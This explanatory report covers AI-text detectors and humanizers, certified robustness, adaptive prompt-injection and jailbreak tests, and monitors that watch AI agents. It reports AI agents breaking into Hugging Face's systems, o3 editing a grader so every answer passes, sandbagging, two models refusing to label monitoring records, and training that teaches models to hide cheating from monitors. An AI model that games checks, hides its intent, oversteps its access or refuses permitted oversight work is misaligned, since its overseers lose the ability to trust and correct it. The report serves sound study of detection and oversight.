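Retraining made the detector flag far more humanized essays, but also over ten times as many human-written ones. In a set of 1,000 essays, 100 of them humanized AI text, the old model would catch 73 of the humanized essays and wrongly flag about two human-written ones, while the new model would catch 97 and wrongly flag about 31. When both models were set to a false positive rate of 5%, the old one caught 95.7% of humanized essays and the new one 98.3%. Much of the improvement in the table therefore comes from flagging more essays of both kinds.

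Masrour and colleagues also trained a humanizer on examples that had got past their detector, but the detector still caught 93% of the humanizer's output. They tried only one round of this attack.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), an independent study, compared three commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages and matching AI text from four models. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without missing much more AI text, and it still caught most passages that a humanizer called StealthGPT had rewritten. According to a summary of the paper, GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most cases. Jabarian and Imas did not expect these results to last and recommended regular public audits.

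A different humanizer, Undetectable AI, later got past Pangram. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rewrite the abstracts of 642 published papers, then ran the results through the humanizer. Before this step, Pangram missed 14–19% of the AI versions and GPTZero missed 38–44%. Afterwards, both missed at least 96%. Masrour and colleagues (2025) had ranked Undetectable AI among the humanizers that produced the worst writing, and they left such tools out of the retraining because including them raised false positives to 6%. That may have left a gap in Pangram's detection, though Pangram and Undetectable AI have probably both changed a good deal since.

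Undetectable AI's advantage may not have lasted either. Wang and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard that tests 11 humanizers against seven commercial detectors each month. In October 2026 the detectors gave Undetectable AI's output an average human score of 0.13 out of 1, the lowest of any tool. WriteHuman scored highest, at 0.96. The leaderboard used different texts and more detectors than Karr and colleagues did, so the low score does not prove that the detectors had caught up.

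Humanizers can also introduce errors. WriteHuman changed or dropped 13 of 56 numbers and 8 of 23 names in the leaderboard's texts. Each of the 11 tools altered at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35–65% of the documents that had any. A teacher who knows the subject might notice such errors even in a text that evades the detector. Rewriting does not always help text evade detection, either. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found that light rewriting by a small language model made AI text no harder for any tested detector to distinguish from human writing.

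Wang and colleagues asked a general-purpose AI model called Jev who had written each text. On passages rewritten by a free humanizer, Jev had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.65–0.69 for four older detectors. But at a threshold of 50%, it labelled 24% of the human originals as AI-written.

### What writers learn from running a detector

A student can run an essay through a detector before handing it in, change a few sentences and try again. A card thief who tested this way would use up stolen cards, but a student loses almost nothing when a test fails. Detectors are also getting easier to access. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) reports that Substack, a newsletter platform, lets readers scan posts with Pangram. In March 2026 Pangram released downloadable versions of its detector. The company can limit or record tests on its website, but not those people run on their own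 computers. The downloadable versions may differ from the paid one, so text that passes one will not necessarily pass the other.

Anthropic gives writers much less feedback. According to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, it limits access to its text watermark detector to organisations such as regulators, news media, researchers and schools, along with some businesses that must check their own output. Edwards reports that in August 2026 a developer named Guillaume Meyer released a tool that he said removed the watermark. Most people who use the tool cannot check whether it works. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite would remove the mark, while light editing probably would not. Edwards also reports that a Californian law will require free detection tools from 2027. Writers could use these too.

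### False accusations

A plagiarism checker can show the passage that a student copied. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, who used to build such tools, objects that an AI detector produces only a number, and that a university may accuse a student on that basis alone. The accused student has no source to dispute. Writers whose work editors have rejected face the same difficulty, according to Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*

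Detectors were often inaccurate in 2023. OpenAI withdrew its detector that July, six months after releasing it, because of its low accuracy. The same year, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays, probably because people writing in a second language use a smaller and more predictable vocabulary. Fortune (2023) quoted the writer Janelle Shane's conclusion that a student who used AI to reword an essay was less likely to be flagged than one who had never used it.

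Critics of detectors still cite the 61% false positive rate for learners of English, but it is probably far too high for today's best products. Masrour and colleagues drew their test essays from collections in which learners had written about 39% of the essays. If the tested essays had the same mix, the rate for learners was at most about 4% with GPTZero and 9% with Pangram's retrained model. Those limits assume that every false positive was a learner's essay. Pangram ran the test itself and did not report results for learners separately.

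Other recent tests found no false positives. Karr and colleagues found none for Pangram or GPTZero among abstracts from 2013–2015. *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* reports that Pangram rated as human all 278 responses that Reagle's students had written before ChatGPT existed. That result is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1%, which could mean hundreds of false accusations a year at a large university. None of these tests measured the rate for non-native writers.

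People who write their own text and then polish it with AI face a greater risk of being accused. When Karr and colleagues had an AI model improve the wording of human-written abstracts, Pangram flagged 64–80% of the results and GPTZero 38–49%. A student who did this would be far more likely to be accused than one who generated the whole essay and humanized it. The model could do more than correct grammar, so the rates for simple proofreading may be lower. Watermarks raise a similar problem. If someone writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it, the translation carries the watermark because Claude generated every English word.

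Users can also misread the results. Pangram estimates what percentage of a text is AI-written, and deBoer, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, finds that many people take "100% AI" to mean that the detector is 100% certain. The consequences can be serious. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes disciplinary action against students, and death threats, over AI use that was sometimes only suspected.

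Karr and colleagues recommend treating a detector's flag as weak evidence and asking the student for earlier drafts, the revision history and an explanation of the work. A determined cheat could fake the drafts, but would still have to answer questions about the essay.

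## What robustness guarantees cover

Most of the detectors described so far did well on previously collected fakes but worse when people tried to evade them. Developers want stronger assurance than a good test score. They use "robust" for three different things: a cryptographic guarantee, a mathematical certificate and a report that known attacks failed.

A cryptographic guarantee depends on a secret key. A forger who lacks the issuing country's key cannot sign the data in a passport chip, however well the forger understands the system. Cryptographers define security against every attacker with a realistic amount of computing power, so the guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But it covers only the signature. Nikon's camera put valid signatures on a false record, and the chip in a stolen passport is still genuine.

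A certificate is a proof that a learned model, such as a neural network that classifies pictures, will give the same answer for a particular input after any change within a stated set. The proof doesn't depend on secrecy, so it holds even if the attacker has a full copy of the model. It doesn't cover changes outside the set.

Most claims that a detector is robust are empirical, meaning that testers tried some attacks and the attacks failed. This is useful evidence, but it cannot rule out a better attack that they didn't try.

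### Randomised smoothing

An attacker can often change a neural network's answer by altering a picture too slightly for anyone to notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much protection a simple defense gives. The software adds random noise to each of many copies of the picture, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Because the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the change has little effect on the result.

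If the winning answer has more than half of the votes, no change smaller than R can alter it, where

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, which sets how strong it is.
- p is the probability that the model gives the winning answer for a noisy copy.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it.
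- R is the certified radius. To measure a change against it, square the change to each value in the picture, add up the squares and take the square root. The values run from 0 to 1.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, R is about 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst model that would give the winning answer with probability p. For that model, a change of size d lowers the winner's share of the votes to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a change of 0.3 would lower the share from 90% to 75% at worst, and a change of 0.64 could lower it to 50%, at which point another answer might win. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

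Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which classifies 100,000 noisy copies and uses a cautious lower estimate of p, leaving a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. If the lower estimate is one half or less, the software returns no answer. Even if all 100,000 copies got the same answer, the radius at σ = 0.5 would be only about 1.9.

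Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The table shows their best results for each radius.

| Radius | Correct, with a certificate of at least this radius | Correct when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% |

Stronger noise allows larger certified radii but causes more mistakes on unaltered inputs. A certificate guarantees only that small changes to the input will not alter the answer, so even a wrong answer can have a large certified radius.

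These radii are small. On the usual scale of 255 brightness levels, a change of size 1 could alter a single value by the full 255, or 1,000 values by 8 each. Making a whole 224 by 224 colour picture one level brighter is a change of about 1.5, because the picture has about 150,000 values. A certificate with a radius of 0.64 does not cover that change, even though nobody would notice it and the model would probably still give the same answer.

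Researchers have improved on the 2019 result. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), training the model on attacked pictures and tuning the strength of the noise each gave larger radii. Noise that is stronger in some directions than in others can certify regions of other shapes. The overview also mentions negative results about the method. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) extends the theory from single pictures to a model's expected performance on the inputs it is likely to receive. All of this work still concerns limited numerical changes to an input that somebody else supplied.

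### Frauds outside the certified set

Payment scams rarely involve the small input changes that robustness guarantees cover. When a caller posing as a police officer persuades a woman to move her savings, nobody has altered the data that her bank's software checks. A guarantee that the fraud score would stay the same if the amount changed by €50 would be true but would not help her. Fraudsters who switched from card details to loyalty-point accounts bypassed the merchants' card checks, so no guarantee about those checks could have applied.

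In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sorted attacks by what the attacker is free to submit and looked for a realistic example of each.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given item with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given item with any changes that keep its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to avoid a copyright filter |
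| Anything that looks ordinary | A disguise worn past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Anything that does a certain job | Spam that delivers an advert, or working malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face used to unlock a stolen phone |

Most research on defences at the time assumed something close to the first row. But people watching a pirated boxing match do not mind an odd border around the picture, and spammers design their picture adverts from scratch, so the adverts have no original to resemble.

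A common example in that research was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway, because signs also blow down in the wind.

A limit on changes is sometimes realistic. Spammers who add too many innocent words spoil their own advert, so a proof that no 20 added words could get a certain message past a filter would be useful. Spammers could still get around it by putting the advert in a picture, because the proof covers only added words.

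### Research attacks and real ones

Apruzzese and his colleagues made a similar complaint in 2022, using evidence from companies. They found no recorded incident that involved gradients, and they also examined a commercial phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages, which experts then had to check by hand. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Most of the detector's failures came from ordinary changes that its developers could not have predicted.

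They also describe Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers. The early layers block attacks at scale, including attempts to learn the system's rules by repeated testing. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning helps most. The result depends on several layers and is delayed, and a spammer may not even know that a learned model was involved. Beating one model in a laboratory is therefore equivalent to beating only part of such a system.

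Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries (test inputs sent to the detector), but this can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team used only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences and found that only three gave any cost in money. They see value in a defence that works only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

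Supporters of worst-case tests usually reply that these tests expose weaknesses that less sophisticated attackers could also find by trial and error. Apruzzese and colleagues also concede that they cannot prove that real attackers never use gradients. A successful gradient-based attack might leave no sign of the method used.

Both sides are right, but about different decisions. A company choosing what to spend money on should start with the attacks it actually faces. Before relying on a detector for something serious, it needs to know what a determined person could do, and the absence of past attempts is poor evidence of that. The argument about gradients matters less for AI systems that take instructions in ordinary language, because anyone who can write a sentence can attempt an attack.

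### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses attacks chosen in advance without regard to the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defence responds and revises the attack. Gilmer and colleagues describe the difference as a question of who moves first. If the attacker must commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train a model to recognise them. If the defender must commit first, the attacker can look for whatever that model misses.

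In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten published methods for detecting altered images and got past all of them. By mid-2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, that study and two others had shown 18 proposed defences to be weaker than their inventors reported. In some papers, the defence seemed to do better against an attacker who knew more about it. Such an attacker can always ignore the extra knowledge, so this result usually means the test was too weak.

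Adversarial training, which adds attacks to the training data, worked better when it searched for new attacks throughout training than when it used a fixed collection. Even then, it protected only against the kind of change used in the search.

Researchers then turned to language models and largely went back to static tests. They studied jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its safety rules, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping that an AI assistant will read them and follow them instead of its user's. Many developers tested their defences against public lists of old attacks.

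In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of these defences with adaptive attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Two defences that add wording to help the model keep to the user's task let through as little as 1% of static attacks but over 95% of adaptive ones. The most resistant of four detectors let through 71% of adaptive attacks.

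They also held a contest with over 500 participants. The participants and an automated search both attempted a selection of the tasks. The search succeeded on 69% of these, and the participants collectively succeeded on all of them.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail, not how expensive it would be to defeat, and they put no tight limit on computing power. They argue, correctly, that a defence that can be broken with a few days of computing is not secure in the way that a cryptographic scheme is. But a few days of computing would still deter somebody who hopes to earn $20. Their automated attack on the detectors also had access to each detector's confidence score, which an operator could keep private. They consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

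### Tests in 2026

Later studies have mostly confirmed the result. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences that protect AI web-browsing agents from deceptive pop-ups. The attacker knew how each defence worked but had no copy of its model, and had ten rounds to improve each pop-up. The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both against 10 set-ups for agents that see only the screen and against 11 for agents that also read the page's code. One of the defences was WARD, which *WARD* (2026) had reported to be robust against adaptive attacks, also with up to ten attempts. *WARD* tested the defence with the same framework that had helped to train it, though on unfamiliar sites and with more attempts, and also used a second test from outside.

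*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks people devised in a public contest now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The Google DeepMind team then built a stronger attacker, a group of AI agents that share notes on what they have tried. These agents could reliably get a model to follow hidden instructions, even one that had seemed robust in public tests. The instructions called for harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, so a model that followed them might still have refused dangerous ones. The team had also switched off the protections that Google runs outside its Gemini models.

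A few defences held, and most of them do not depend on the model's judgement. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, gave a model three secrets and had an automated attacker try to extract them. Every defence that relied on the model failed within 300 rounds of ten attacks each. A simple program that blocked any reply containing text from the secret instructions had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, the researchers also measured leaks by looking for exact text, so a secret in altered form could have got past the program uncounted. The perfect score is therefore largely a result of how they measured leaks. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells checks on such safeguards.

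Progent, another such defence, checks each action an agent proposes against fixed rules about what it may do. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, found that it cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They tried one handwritten attack pattern on a small, weak model and called the result a single data point.

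Rules like these should last longer than a detector because they do not depend on recognising malicious text. Programmers largely solved a similar problem in databases, where attackers typed commands into forms, by fixing the structure of each command before adding what the user typed. Language models have no such firm boundary between instructions and data, so it has to be enforced outside the model. If a rule forbids an assistant to pay anyone new, hidden text cannot override it, but the rule does not prevent misuse of the payments it allows. Most of these systems also trust whatever the user types, so an attacker can get past them by tricking the user into pasting in hostile text, much as a scammer gets past a bank's authentication by tricking the customer.

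*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that also did well. It tracks how a model's internal response to a prompt develops from layer to layer. It still caught 85% of jailbreaks when the attacker knew how it worked and tried to avoid it, while the earlier detectors attacked in the paper caught almost none. However, the same people designed the detector and the attack on it, and they used small models from 2023. Several of the 12 defences that failed in 2025 had also done well in their inventors' own tests.

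### What an honest claim should state

*RAISED* (2026), which presents a way to train AI agents to resist prompt injection, sets a good example. The researchers claim robustness only against static attacks. They also ran an adaptive attack program, but in most set-ups it never achieved even partial success and so had nothing to learn from. They left this test out of their results rather than present it as proof of strength, and called adaptive robustness an open question.

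A robustness claim should first state which changes it assumes the attacker can make. "Robust to changes of size 0.5" and "robust to anything a spammer might send" are very different guarantees, and readers may confuse them.

A robustness guarantee should specify the number of attempts it covers. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in which prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figure for a hundred would be about 99%, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others. Still, someone who saw only the single-attempt figure would badly underestimate a patient attacker. In the tests by Deep and colleagues, none of the defences failed completely in the first 25 rounds, and one that later did lasted until round 277.

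The claim should also state what feedback the attacker got after each attempt, such as a confidence score or only a refusal, and whether real attackers would get the same feedback.

A robustness claim should state the cost of the attack, including computing and people's time, so that readers can compare it with what an attacker could gain.

Finally, a robustness claim should have an expiry date. A certificate applies to one version of a model, so the developer has to recalculate it after retraining. An empirical result can go out of date even if the defender changes nothing, because attackers get better tools. Kurakin and colleagues found that every model they tested became easier to attack when the attacker used a more capable AI.

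A hypothetical claim for an email filter might read: "In November 2026, five experienced testers each spent two days trying to get an advert past this filter, sending up to 1,000 messages each. They could change the text and pictures but not the sending address, and saw only whether each message arrived. Two succeeded. We will repeat the test after the next retraining, or by May 2027." This would be less impressive in a brochure than "blocks 99.9% of spam", but a buyer could learn much more from it.

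## AI monitors that watch other AI systems

AI companies now run detectors on their own AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by running programs and using other software. Unlike fraudsters and spammers, who evade detectors deliberately, an agent can learn to evade one without anyone planning it, because training can reward behaviour that the detector misses.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) explains that the agents were looking for a way to get away with cheating on the test. OpenAI's report on the break-in, quoted in Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), concludes that OpenAI's current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day earlier if it had been running. That is plausible, but OpenAI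 was assessing its own system and already knew what the agents had done.

### What monitors read

A monitor can read an agent's actions, such as the commands it runs and the files it changes. Harm usually comes through actions, but a single action can look innocent. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model had to write a program for a coding contest. The model found that it shared a software library with the grader and edited the scoring function so that every answer would pass. Programmers edit shared libraries all the time, but the model gave itself away in its written reasoning, where it explained that the official scorer would now accept every submission.

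Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model by reading its reasoning as it worked on coding tasks. The weaker model caught far more cheating this way than by reading the actions alone.

The third source is the model's internal activity, the numbers (activations) it computes while it reads and writes. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. The simplest probes add them up with different weights, as a word-based spam filter does with words. Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting models, found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by cheating on a task instead of doing it. The company built probes to detect this signal in real time.

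A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended method, developed at Anthropic. One copy of the model turns a list of activations into a written description. A second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original list. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction close to the original, so the description has to carry much of the information in the activations.

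Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. A monitor that read only the model's words would have missed them. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

Such tools matter more as models need to write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

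### What happens after a flag

In OpenAI's first widely reported system for watching its internal coding agents, a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking read each session after it ended, including the agent's reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*).

By October, OpenAI had several layers of monitoring, which *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists as probes on internal activity, a model that reviews sessions, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. Probes use little enough compute to run on a great deal of activity, while an investigating agent uses more and can look further. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent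 Monitoring Systems*, found gaps in the system as it stood on 21 July, before some of these changes.

A flag raised after a session ends can't undo what the agent did. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore treats monitoring after the fact separately from measures that block an action, such as sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach), reviews of proposed code changes, and classifiers that can stop an agent. Blocking prevents more harm, but each false alarm interrupts legitimate work, as when a bank declines a genuine payment.

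Developers can also halt a whole job. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. An agent can still run many commands in that time.

### How training can teach a model to hide

A model in training can get the same kind of feedback from its reward that a card thief gets from seeing which payments go through. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring ones. If the score includes a penalty for reasoning that a monitor flags, training favours attempts in which the model either did not cheat or cheated without writing anything suspicious.

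An invented example shows how this can happen without any intent to deceive. Initially, a model works honestly in 50% of attempts, cheats and writes down its plan in 45%, and cheats without writing it down in 5%. The average reward is 0.4 for honest work, which often fails, and 1 for cheating. Each round of training multiplies each behaviour's share by e^r, where r is its average reward, and then rescales the shares to total 100%. The table shows the rounded shares after five rounds under three policies. The first has no penalty, the second cuts the reward for cheating with a written plan to zero, and the third repairs the task so that all cheating gets zero reward.

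| Behaviour | Start | No penalty | Penalty for written plans | Repaired task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 50% | 5% | 32% | 88% |
| Cheating with a written plan | 45% | 86% | 4% | 11% |
| Cheating without one | 5% | 10% | 64% | 1% |

With the penalty, the model cheats less than it would without one. But a monitor that reads only the reasoning would show cheating falling from 45% of attempts to 4%, when it had risen from 50% to 68%. Fixing the task works much better because it removes the reward for cheating, however the model describes it. But somebody has to notice the loophole first, and open reasoning is one of the best ways to find it.

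OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which penalising a model's "bad thoughts" left most of its misbehaviour in place and made it hide its intent.

A developer may also score written reasoning by accident. The newsletter Ninzaverse reports that OpenAI broke one of its own training rules, probably a rule against scoring written reasoning, in at least seven released GPT-5 models. The company found out after building a program that spots such mistakes and posts them where all staff can see them.

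Weaker forms of the same pressure are harder to avoid. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags, it may have chosen the best-behaved version or the one whose misbehavior the monitor most often misses. Similarly, rewarding a model for not triggering a probe might lead to a model that cheats less, or one whose cheating no longer produces the signal the probe detects.

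The safest way to use a monitor is to find out what is wrong and then change the task, the data or the scoring. If the developer keeps making changes until the alarms stop, there is still some pressure toward a system that evades the monitor. A separate monitor that plays no part in these decisions would provide a check, because the changes were not chosen to satisfy it.

### How much monitors catch

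Hall and Thompson tested AI monitors on records of agents at work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had collected the records, and people had labelled some of them for misbehaviour. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

The sandbagging result is weaker evidence than it looks. Most models in these records sandbagged because researchers had told them to, and the researchers then edited those instructions out of the reasoning. A model that had learned to sandbag during training might leave different traces. The records were also fixed in advance, so the test was static. Two newer models that Hall and Thompson wanted to try as monitors, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the records.

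OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, which appears to describe the same study, gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. A monitor with a 5% false positive rate and 98% sensitivity would produce that ratio if about 3% of the sessions contained misbehaviour. If only one session in 10,000 did, it would raise about 510 false alarms for each real catch.

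A monitor with too many false alarms to act on can still help to measure how common misbehaviour is. If it flags a share q of all sessions, and its sensitivity s and false positive rate f are known, then the true share of bad sessions is

b = (q − f) / (s − f).

Suppose a monitor with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 7% of sessions. The formula gives a true share of about 2.7%, but it doesn't identify which flagged sessions are bad. Hall and Thompson likewise conclude that monitors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every case. When misbehaviour is rare, a small error in the false positive rate can change the estimate a lot. If the false positive rate in this example were 6%, the true share would be about 1.4%.

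### How far the comparison with fraud holds

Serious misbehaviour by AI agents, like card fraud, is rare and hard to count. In March 2026, according to Tarre, OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how many cases its monitor missed in real use. The monitor had flagged everything that employees reported on their own, but employees notice only some of what agents do. Banks hear about missed fraud from cardholders months later, but there is no equivalent source of reports when an agent quietly does a piece of research badly.

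OpenAI now audits samples of its agents' activity for cases its monitors missed, and tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. An audit helps only if the auditor can recognise what the monitor missed. If a developer uses another AI model as the auditor and trains the monitor on its verdicts, the monitor learns the auditor's mistakes, much as an email filter could learn from spammers' false votes.

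False alarms delay the developer's work and take up staff time, but the losses from a break-in can fall on somebody else, as in card fraud. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The comparison breaks down over how much control the defender has. A bank cannot change what thieves want, whereas a developer decides what a model gets rewarded for. A developer can also look inside the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. And it can put the model in the same situation again and again. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of attempts at a certain task. One attempt will probably show nothing, but in 100 attempts the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

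1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

No bank can rerun a thief's evening 100 times with small changes to see what made the difference.

Reruns are less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem for tests with a fixed set of situations. The company therefore also monitors models during training and real use, simulates real use, and has auditors look for hidden problems.

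An AI developer can also pause training, whereas a bank can close accounts but cannot shut down the fraud industry. According to a report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, OpenAI paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and held back a larger training run. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intend. Pausing is expensive, so a developer probably needs stronger evidence to justify it than a stream of mostly false alarms.

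In other respects a bank has an easier job, because its software only has to judge whether a payment fits the customer. A monitor may have to judge whether a long piece of code contains a deliberate flaw, and the agent that wrote the code may be at least as capable as the monitor. Baker and colleagues showed that a weaker monitor can succeed when the stronger model writes down its plan, but this is little evidence of how well the monitor would do without that plan.

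The monitor may also be too similar to the agent. METR's investigators spent roughly $400,000 using AI models to read about 1,300 records of the July incident, some of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. They warned that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and acknowledged that their methods would not have protected them if the models doing the analysis had been deceptive. Fraudsters sometimes bribe an employee to learn how a detector works, but a monitor that shares its training with the agent might accept the agent's excuses without any bribe or agreement.

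### Ten acts and one blind spot

Repetition should favour the defender. Suppose a monitor has a 30% chance of detecting each harmful act, and an agent has to commit ten of them to do serious damage. If each detection is independent of the others, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

On average, the monitor would catch the agent by about the third or fourth act, so even a mediocre monitor would be a strong defence against any plan with many steps.

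But the 30% could also mean that the monitor always recognises 30% of methods and never recognises the rest. If the agent uses the same method for all ten acts, the monitor either catches the first one or misses all ten, so the chance of catching the agent stays at 30%. The same applies to ten copies of one model that all use the same method. A test that measured detection one act at a time would give 30% under either interpretation.

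Reality may lie in between. If half the methods were invisible to the monitor and it had a 60% chance of catching each use of the others, the average chance per act would still be 30%, but the chance of catching at least one of ten acts that all used the same method would be about 50%. To find out which case applies, testers have to measure whole sequences of acts and check whether the misses cluster.

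If a monitor misses the same methods every time it reads a session, adding a different kind of monitor helps more than having the first one read again. If the second also recognises 30% of methods, its blind spots are unrelated to those of the first, and both read every session, together they would catch the agent 51% of the time. A second monitor that checks only what the first has flagged can remove false alarms, but it can't find anything the first missed. Probes and a model that reads the reasoning might make a good pair because they use different evidence, while two language models from the same company might not.

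Repeated checks also multiply false alarms. In a hypothetical company, agents complete 200,000 sessions a day, 20 of them harmful, and a monitor checks ten acts in each session. If the monitor wrongly flags one honest act in 1,000 and its errors are independent, it will flag about 1% of honest sessions, or nearly 2,000 a day. Reviewing these flagged honest sessions at 15 minutes each would take about 500 hours a day, or 62 people working full time.

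| | Detections independent | Fully shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions caught, out of 20 | about 19 | about 6 |
| Honest sessions flagged | about 2,000 | about 2,000 |
| Share of alarms that are right | about 1% | about 0.3% |

An automated reviewer between the monitor and the staff could make this manageable. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms, about 100 would remain, and three people could check them. If it also wrongly dismissed 10% of the real cases, the company would miss about two of the 19 harmful sessions in the first column. That trade-off is worthwhile unless the reviewer tends to dismiss the most convincing cases, as a model that adopts the agent's point of view might. If the monitor also blocked each flagged action until somebody approved it, nearly 2,000 harmless sessions a day would stall.

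### Whether monitors can keep up

In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Jacob Steinhardt (2026) of the research organisation Transluce argues that oversight can improve by the same means as the models themselves. He proposes training a model on a large and varied collection of experiments on another model, then rewarding it for oversight tasks whose answers researchers can verify. The resulting assistant could answer questions such as whether the other model has an objective it would not disclose, or whether its written reasoning determines its answers. It would turn each question into something testable and produce data to support its answer.

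This would address one weakness of current monitors, which mostly read whatever an agent leaves behind. Steinhardt's proposal is still a research plan, and it depends on finding enough oversight questions with verifiable answers. The answers to the most important questions, about goals that a model conceals, are the hardest to verify. Researchers can practice on models trained to have a known hidden goal. In one automated test of this kind, agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better when they used Anthropic's written descriptions of the model's internal activity. But a goal that researchers put into a model may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

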